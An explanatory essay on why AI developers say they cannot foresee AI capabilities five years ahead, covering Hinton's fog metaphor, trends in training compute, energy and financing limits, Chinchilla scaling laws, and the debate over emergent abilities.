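# Uncertainty about AI capabilities five years ahead, and why developers say they are "in a fog"

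## What do AI developers mean by being "in a fog"?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, which require enormous computing power. The companies have to commit to that power years before they use it, because data centres need land, chips and electricity. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024. It adds that the largest American cloud companies were spending several times that sum on AI computing infrastructure in 2025.

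An AI company that orders a data centre knows roughly how much computing power it will get, but far less about what the resulting AI systems will be able to do, and even less the further ahead it looks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025, "No one knows what happens next."

### The fog comparison

"In a fog" is a fair paraphrase of the position these developers are in. Although it is hard to prove, no current developer seems to have used those exact words in public, and the word "fog" does not appear in the body of the OpenAI paper. The image comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

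Hinton explained the fog comparison in an interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, which CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* reproduces. He said that predicting the future is like looking into fog: the view is clear for a year or two, perhaps a few, and "beyond that you have no idea". He added that nobody ten years ago would have predicted the present state of AI, so whatever happens ten years from now is probably something nobody can predict today. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay on the same interview, includes an opening condition that the shorter quotation omits. Hinton was talking about things that grow exponentially, and he said only that AI "may be" one of them.

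Hinton used the image of fog long before chatbots made it topical. His 2012 online course on neural networks ends with an optional three-minute video titled "The fog of progress", according to the lecture list, *Video Lectures Help*. The University of Toronto's *Biographical Information* page for Hinton lists the course as his.

The physics of fog explains why he chose it over, say, darkness. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share that survives a distance *d* is e^(−*kd*), where *k* stands for the thickness of the fog. If a fog removes half the light every ten metres, a driver receives half the light from a car ten metres ahead, a quarter at twenty metres, about 3% at fifty and about 0.1% at a hundred. In this example, the car becomes too faint to see at around fifty metres. Fog looks like a wall because the light has dropped below what the eye can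 detect, even though the fog itself doesn't change at that distance.

On a clear night, a tail-light dims with distance only because its light spreads out, so it looks a quarter as bright at a hundred metres as at fifty. In the fog just described, it dims by a further factor of 32 between those distances. A driver who judges by clear nights will therefore expect to see much further than the fog allows. Brighter lamps help surprisingly little. Ignoring the spreading of light, doubling a lamp's power makes it visible only ten metres further away. If forecasting works the same way, doubling what we know about AI today would let us see further ahead by some fixed period, perhaps a short one.

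Hinton's comparison to fog holds to the extent that AI grows exponentially and nobody knows the rate well. An exponential process multiplies by the same factor every year, so anyone who knew the factor exactly could calculate the value in year five. But a small error in the factor compounds every year, just as the dimming of light in fog compounds with distance. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and might either double or triple every year. After one year, the two estimates are 2 and 3. After five years they are 32 and 243, nearly eight times apart, and after ten years they are almost 58 times apart.

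The fog metaphor is misleading in one respect. Fog hides a road that already exists, whereas the future of AI depends partly on what the companies decide to build and how fast they build it.

Hinton is also no longer a developer. He left Google in 2023 and, according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, has stopped doing research to warn people about the dangers. He has no product to promote, but he also can't see the models that companies are testing and have not yet released. He has been unable to see ahead before. In an excerpt from *The God Test* published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls interviewing him in 1983, when Hinton was a cheerful advocate for an unfashionable research programme. Wright argues that the power of today's language models was already implicit in that programme, but only vaguely, and that neither Hinton nor anyone else would fully grasp the implication until much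 later.

The closest statements from people who do build these systems are plainer. Pruet and colleagues write that the growth of computing "can at least be approximated", while the range of uncertainties about AI is "so large as to be unhelpful". They were writing about international security, so the second remark covers AI's effects on relations between states as well as what models will be able to do. They are blunter about whether AI will speed up science, where they see "no sound ability to project into the future".

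Altman's remark is harder to use as evidence because it specifies no timeframe or quantity. "What happens next" could mean the next model or the next decade of economic history. Six months earlier, in January 2025, he had said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Someone can hold both views, as Szilard did about the atomic bomb (discussed below), but a reader who sees only one will misunderstand what the company thinks it knows.

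### Models, compute and capability

In this field, a model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Each number sets the strength of one connection in the network. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Nobody sets those numbers by hand. Hinton explained why in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), using the example of spotting a bird in a photograph. An engineer could in principle build detectors for small pieces of edge, combine them to detect possible beaks and eyes, and combine those to detect a bird's head when a beak and an eye are in the right position. But birds vary in size, colour and posture, and a network that could handle them all would need at least a billion connections,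 too many for people to set. *Training* sets them automatically. A program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error.

Developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do mainly because they have no design from which to calculate it, the way an engineer can calculate from drawings how much load a bridge will carry. They learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training it, and the results sometimes surprise them.

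*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is usually measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Large training runs take more than 10^25 FLOPs. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need about twelve days at full efficiency, which no real run achieves. Compute is comparatively easy to plan because developers can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the time available.

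*Training compute* is used once, to build the model, and *inference compute* is used every time the model runs afterwards. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in one day several times the text of all the books ever written. Inference compute matters for forecasting as well as for cost, because it affects what a model can do. In autumn 2024, OpenAI announced models that use extra compute to reason before they answer, and results on many difficult problems immediately jumped. With enough compute to think them through, a model can do some tasks that it fails when it answers quickly. A complete account of what a model can do therefore has to specify how much inference compute it may use.

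A *capability* is what a model can do when it has suitable tools and instructions, regardless of how many people use it for that purpose. To measure capabilities, researchers score one model after another on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They can graph the scores, but the scores may not track the ability people care about. A model might score 90% on a set of programming exercises and still be of little help on a large software project.

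### Inputs, capabilities and effects

People who talk about "the future of AI" may be forecasting chips, AI capabilities or social change, and much of the confusion about what developers mean by being "in a fog" comes from not distinguishing between these.

Inputs are the chips, electricity and buildings that companies buy, and the compute these provide. They have units and prices, and because construction takes time, part of what will exist in two or three years is already on order. Pruet and colleagues call the growth of computing approximable because technological trends and economics limit it. Input forecasts can still fail, for instance if investors lose patience, but they fail in ways familiar to people who forecast steel or electricity demand.

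Capabilities are what the models can do with those inputs. Forecasting them requires knowing how much skill a given amount of compute will produce, and skill has no natural unit. Nobody can say that a model will be 40% better at biology the way an engineer can say that a data centre will draw 40% more power.

Effects are what AI capabilities lead to in the world, such as jobs lost or created, economic growth, scientific discoveries, accidents and deliberate harm. They also depend on other factors, including law, habit, competition and how quickly organisations adapt. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner who faces a feast with his jaw wired shut.

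Hinton made the same distinction when Tyson's co-hosts asked him whether AI was a bubble. He said it could be one in two senses. AI might not work as well as people hoped, and never become able to replace all human intellectual labour, or it might work and the companies might still not get their money back. He thought the second was more likely, because the companies had not considered the social consequences of replacing so many jobs. Tyson pointed out that people without incomes make poor customers. A forecaster could therefore be right about every capability for five years and still lose a lot of money by misjudging the effects.

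The uncertainty accumulates along this chain. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if artificial general intelligence needs only a training run 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. One can estimate when a run of that size might become affordable, but the whole economic result depends on whether it would be enough, which is a question about capabilities.

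When a developer says they don't know what is coming, it helps to ask which of these they mean. The inputs are the least uncertain, such as a company's chip orders for next year. Hinton's "no idea" would be an odd description of those, but it fits the labour market in 2036 fairly well.

### Intervals and ignorance

Developers who say they have "no idea" what AI will be able to do rarely mean it literally, even about the period they find hardest to predict. In the interview with Tyson, Hinton said he suspected that AI would eventually surpass people at everything, one area at a time. Fortune reports that he has also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives at 10% to 20%. These claims about that period may be wrong, but someone with no knowledge at all would have no grounds for making them.

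Hinton is giving a *probabilistic forecast* there, which attaches a probability to an outcome instead of saying whether it will occur. Gizmodo reports another, from an expert panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel considered a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and gave it a 23% chance of arriving on the schedule that technology leaders had promised. Gizmodo presented this as a rebuff to the industry, and it did contradict the leaders' confidence. But 23%, nearly the chance of tossing two heads in a row, is still high for an event that would upend most professions.

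When the forecast concerns a quantity, the forecaster can give an *interval*, meaning a range together with the probability that the true value will fall inside it. For the quantity that might double or triple each year, a forecaster might give an 80% interval of 30-fold to 250-fold growth over five years. Such an interval usually leaves a 10% chance that growth falls below 30-fold and a 10% chance that it exceeds 250-fold. Even this very wide range makes a mere tripling over five years improbable, which is a reason to reconsider any plan that assumes one.

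Whether a single interval contains the true value says little about the forecaster's judgment. But if a forecaster gives a hundred 80% intervals, about eighty should contain the true value; if only fifty do, the forecaster was overconfident. Forecasting researchers therefore collect many predictions and check them later, as Epoch AI did with 421 people's forecasts about AI progress in 2025. Wide intervals that reflect a forecaster's real uncertainty hold up better under this check than confident, narrow ones.

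A wide forecast can still be useful for decisions. Suppose a company's 80% interval for the arrival of some dangerous ability runs from one year to eight. The company cannot schedule its safeguards for a particular date, but it knows there is a one in ten chance of needing them within the year, which is a good reason to start now.

The page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the website If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He knew that they were possible and would matter enormously, and the warning was worth sending even though he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

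A forecaster can only give a range for a quantity they have thought to estimate. In 2016, a careful person could have estimated, with wide margins, the compute of the largest training run ten years later, but hardly anyone would have thought to estimate how much a language model improves when it reasons for longer before answering. This kind of ignorance may be closest to what Hinton has in mind when he looks back ten years.

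## How fast is computing power growing, and can the growth last until 2031?

The compute that goes into the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade. Epoch AI estimated that range by fitting trends to models released between 2010 and May 2024. Its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, puts growth for leading language models since 2020 at 5 times a year, which means doubling about every five months. The total increase over that period is about 10,000-fold.

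The exact rate depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models at any given time grew 4.2 times a year after 2018, with a 90% interval from 3.6 to 4.9. That estimate excludes two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that used an unusual amount of compute for its time. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3. Over five years, compute would grow 1,300-fold at the higher rate and 390-fold at the lower one, so the choice to include AlphaGo changes the projection for 2031 by a factor of about three.

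A forecaster in 2020 could still have used the trend to predict GPT-4's training compute fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and had trained it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives 10^25 FLOPs by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. This test is a little generous, because the 4-to-5 range is based partly on the models it is supposed to predict. Someone with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to allow for growth of anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year, which gives 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate is near the middle of that tenfold range.

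### How outsiders estimate a training run

Some developers publish the compute used to train a model, but for many models Epoch AI has to estimate it. *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch AI's database, describes the methods, including one based on the hardware used. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained an image model called ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Training runs typically reach only 30% to 50% of a chip's top speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 30%, the training compute is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs.

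Another method is to count the operations directly. For each fragment of text, a network performs about two operations per connection to produce its output, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the connections takes about four more per connection. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × connections × fragments of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion fragments, which gives the 3 × 10^23 above.

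When a company reveals neither its hardware nor the size of its model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is a reasonable last resort, but it assumes a link between compute and performance, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of that link.

The errors can be large. Epoch AI gives its best estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, its middling ones a factor of 10, and those it labels speculative a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its figure rests on second-hand reports. So is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI placed between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOPs based on the probable size of an earlier Anthropic model. If a law applies only above a set number of FLOPs, errors this large can leave outsiders unsure whether it covers a model.

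These errors matter less for the trend. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is a little over two years. Random errors also tend to cancel across many models, but the greater worry now is an error common to all the recent models, which would not cancel. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025.

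In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew about fourfold a year. The trend therefore held for at least a year after the data behind the original estimate ended. But at fivefold growth a year, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOPs by the summer of 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody did and the figure is not public, or whether growth has slowed.

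### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI measured how the three parts of training compute have grown since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of the chips by 1.41. The product of these factors is 3.6, which is lower than the 4.2 that Epoch AI gets from training compute directly, because many models lack a figure for one or more of the parts.

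Run length is the part closest to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because the developer finishes with a model built on ageing chips and methods and may do better to start later. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in computing power would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by paying for more chips.

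The growth in compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar split for the past decade, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.5 a year and investment growing by a factor of 2.5.

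Over the next five years, growth in compute per dollar is more dependable than growth in spending. Compute per dollar has improved at about the same rate for six decades, although in spurts as new chips arrive. Spending has been growing from a small base, and it depends on decisions that a board or a lender can quickly reverse. An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

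### Five years of compounding

The table shows what three plausible growth rates would produce over five years. It starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOPs and a cost of about $500 million, the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The cost column assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, so the same amount of compute would cost about one-seventh as much after five years.

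| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Largest run after 5 years | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOPs | about $17 billion |
| 4 times | 4 | 64 | 1,024 | 5 × 10^29 FLOPs | about $70 billion |
| 5 times | 5 | 125 | 3,125 | 1.6 × 10^30 FLOPs | about $210 billion |

Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and the largest training run of 2026 may be several times bigger. If it is, every entry for FLOPs is too low by the same factor, regardless of the year. An error in the growth rate compounds instead, so after five years the fastest path reaches 13 times as many FLOPs as the slowest.

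The uncertainty is easier to plan around when expressed in dates rather than as a factor of 13. A run 243 times larger than today's would arrive after about three and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year, and after five years if it grows threefold. Someone planning for that run would have the date wrong by about a year and a half at most, provided growth stays between those rates.

Few forecasts of AI capability can be pinned down that well. Genewein and colleagues call forecasting compute "more tractable" than forecasting what it will produce, because its growth has been steady. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, count compute trends among the inputs that carry real predictive signal. (Methods improve as well, so each FLOP also achieves more than it used to, but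 that is a separate and less certain gain.)

Short-range forecasts of spending can be very accurate. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would together spend $155.1 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure) in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. This was among the easiest forecasts of this kind, because the quarter was already under way and much of the equipment was presumably on order.

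Data centres under construction give forecasters a longer view. Epoch AI tracks individual sites and measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. These dates can change, sometimes to earlier ones. A previous Epoch AI essay expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. The list of future record-holders ends in January 2028, so for the last three years of a five-year forecast, forecasters have few planned sites to count and must extrapolate from past growth.

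### Electricity, chips and memory

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to New York state. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, faster than its power capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If its power capacity kept tripling each year, it would pass 450 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States today. OpenAI's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 already implies slower growth.

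The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so an owner could pay much more for power without greatly raising the total cost. Getting enough power to the right place in time is harder, because the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

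Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Buyers want more computing power than they can get. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30%. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of text the world's chips could process was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold.

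The fast memory attached to each processor has risen from 52% of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to 63% now, according to Epoch AI. A memory shortage can hold up AI chips even when there is plenty of capacity to make the processors. Supply can also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the combined computing power of shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom supplies for Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

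### Construction time

Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow for one reason alone, which is that larger projects take longer. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying chips for up to $1 billion takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, perhaps with its own power plant, takes two to three. A project of around $300 billion needs more chips than existing factories can make, and building a new factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

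The delay matters because investors are cautious. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. If each round takes longer than the one before, the growth rate falls even when every round succeeds. Epoch AI gives the example of a company with $15 billion of compute that grows 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would get there around 2035.

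Spending has so far grown faster than the factor of 2.2 a year that this argument starts from. That figure comes from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing by a factor of 3 a year at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic. Some companies have also built data centres much faster than the usual lead times, including xAI, which finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

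The lead-time argument could still hold, because the longest delays come with projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and no single company has yet tried to build at that scale. Chip factories are also harder to speed up than data centres. The argument is probably right that longer lead times will slow growth, but its 2035 estimate depends on a growth rate that is already out of date.

Lead times limit a developer's total stock of compute, but Epoch AI noted that the compute used for one training run can grow faster than the total if the developer gives that run a larger share. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Its figures ran to mid-2025, so that period would end in 2026 or 2027, about when training runs may also stop getting longer.

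OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world total if they took a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry expands the world's stock.

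If training compute grows fourfold a year for two more years and then 2.5-fold a year for three, in line with recent growth in chip sales, it will increase 250-fold in total. That is almost the same as steady threefold annual growth, shown in the top row of the table. The fivefold annual growth in the bottom row would require overcoming each of these limits in turn. The slower rates therefore look more likely over five years, although compute would still grow enormously.

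### Finance

Epoch AI expects the world's capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have absorbed the spare capacity, that spending would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing 4 times a year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of present world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

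That limit applies at the end of the decade. A more immediate question is whether companies can raise the money for their current plans, since they can no longer rely on profits alone. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Lenders have been willing to fill the gap. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stopped paying.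 Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and last in line for repayment, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system.

Anthropic's deal shows how trouble at one company could spread to another. Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and it guarantees the debt that pays for them. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a customer and would also owe that customer's lenders. Epoch AI and the Bank can therefore both be right, because the money is available today but the arrangements that make it available could also cause it to run out suddenly. A credit squeeze would probably take a year or two to fully affect the world's compute, because builders would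 still finish many of the sites they had already financed.

### Training, experiments and customers

Even a perfect forecast of a company's total compute would not be enough to predict the size of its next model. Companies use the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and they can quickly change the share each use gets.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, basic research and artificial training data. The final runs therefore took about 7% of the total, so OpenAI could have trained a model several times larger without buying more chips by giving up some research or turning away some customers.

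The share can also shrink. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's finding that it gained more from extra *post-training*, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through problems, than from a larger initial run. OpenAI did not yet know how to do this well on a very large model, and faced competitive pressure to release something. A prediction of GPT-5's training compute based on OpenAI's data centres would have been too high. Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to use the new methods at larger scale.

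Customers compete for the same chips, and the capacity to serve them has become harder to measure in FLOPs because running a model for many users also depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

Companies even rent capacity to their rivals. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, to train and serve its own models. The agreement didn't change the world's total stock of compute, but any forecast of what either company could train had to change.

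## How much capability does more computing power buy?

If a developer knew exactly how much computing power its next model would get, it could predict fairly precisely how well the model would guess the next word of a text. Predicting what the model could do for a user is much harder, because better guessing does not improve the model's work at a fixed rate.

### From compute to loss

In the first stage of training, called *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, because e^(−1.94) is about 0.14.

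Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connections in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E reflects the unpredictability of text, since even a perfect model could not always predict which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The second term is the prediction error added by having too small a network, and the third is the error added by having too little text. Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a *scaling law*.

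Hoffmann's team tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. With a hundred times as much compute, a developer could make both the network and the training text ten times larger. The two terms would shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss would fall to about 1.81.

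The improvement from a hundredfold increase in compute looks small because training could remove at most 0.25 of the original loss. The extra compute removes half of that, and halving the remainder would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

The constants turned out to need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The original error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 after the hundredfold increase. The correction also resolved a contradiction,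 because the old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while Hoffmann's other methods pointed to the 20 that the team actually used. (Many developers now go far above 20 on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run.)

An earlier scaling law had misled developers more seriously. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most additional compute should go into larger networks rather than more text. For 10^21 FLOPs of training compute, they calculated an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The trend in the Hoffmann team's results also curved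 slightly as the models grew, so a line fitted to the smallest models would have given different predictions from one fitted to the largest.

The text and the way developers divide it into tokens also affect how quickly the loss falls. In Hoffmann's experiments, the removable loss shrank roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.154), so a hundredfold increase in compute halves it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used different text and tokens and measured an exponent of −0.093. At that rate, the same increase removes only about a third of the removable loss.

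Uncertainty about how fast compute will grow over five years creates very little uncertainty about pre-training loss. If a developer spent Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOPs entirely on pre-training, at 20 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's original formula would give a loss of 1.78. After five years, the loss would be 1.73 if compute grew threefold each year and 1.72 if it grew fivefold. Compute would differ 13-fold between the two cases, but loss would differ by only about 0.01. Nobody fitted the formula to runs that large, so the second decimal place is unreliable, but the curve is so flat at that scale that the gap would still be small.

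### From loss to tasks

A small difference in loss can matter a lot. Before Chinchilla, DeepMind built Gopher with about the same compute, but with four times as many parameters and about a quarter as much text. The formula puts their losses only about 0.05 apart, but Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. The improvement was uneven, as Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

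A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden gain on a task. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of success is *p*^10.

| Accuracy on each digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

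While accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, the model appears unable to do the task at all. A further rise to 95% takes it from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many jumps of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, and then scores rose sharply.

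Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer's team instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct string of digits, the improvement was smooth. By choosing a harsh enough metric, they also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

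Schaeffer's team was probably right about what happens inside the models. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on the right answers was improving while scores were still flat. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one fatal error still doesn't run, so the jump is real for anyone who uses the model. Forecasters can predict it only if they know which partial successes to measure. That is easy for arithmetic but much harder for breaking into a computer network, where nobody knows in advance how many steps a model must get right or which will be hardest for it.

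Multiple-choice tests add another complication because a model's score depends partly on how much probability it gives to the wrong options. It earns a point when it rates the right option above every wrong one, whereas its loss on ordinary text depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers would like to predict an expensive model's score by extrapolating from the scores of a few cheap ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data to see how often this should work. After a suitable transformation, task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

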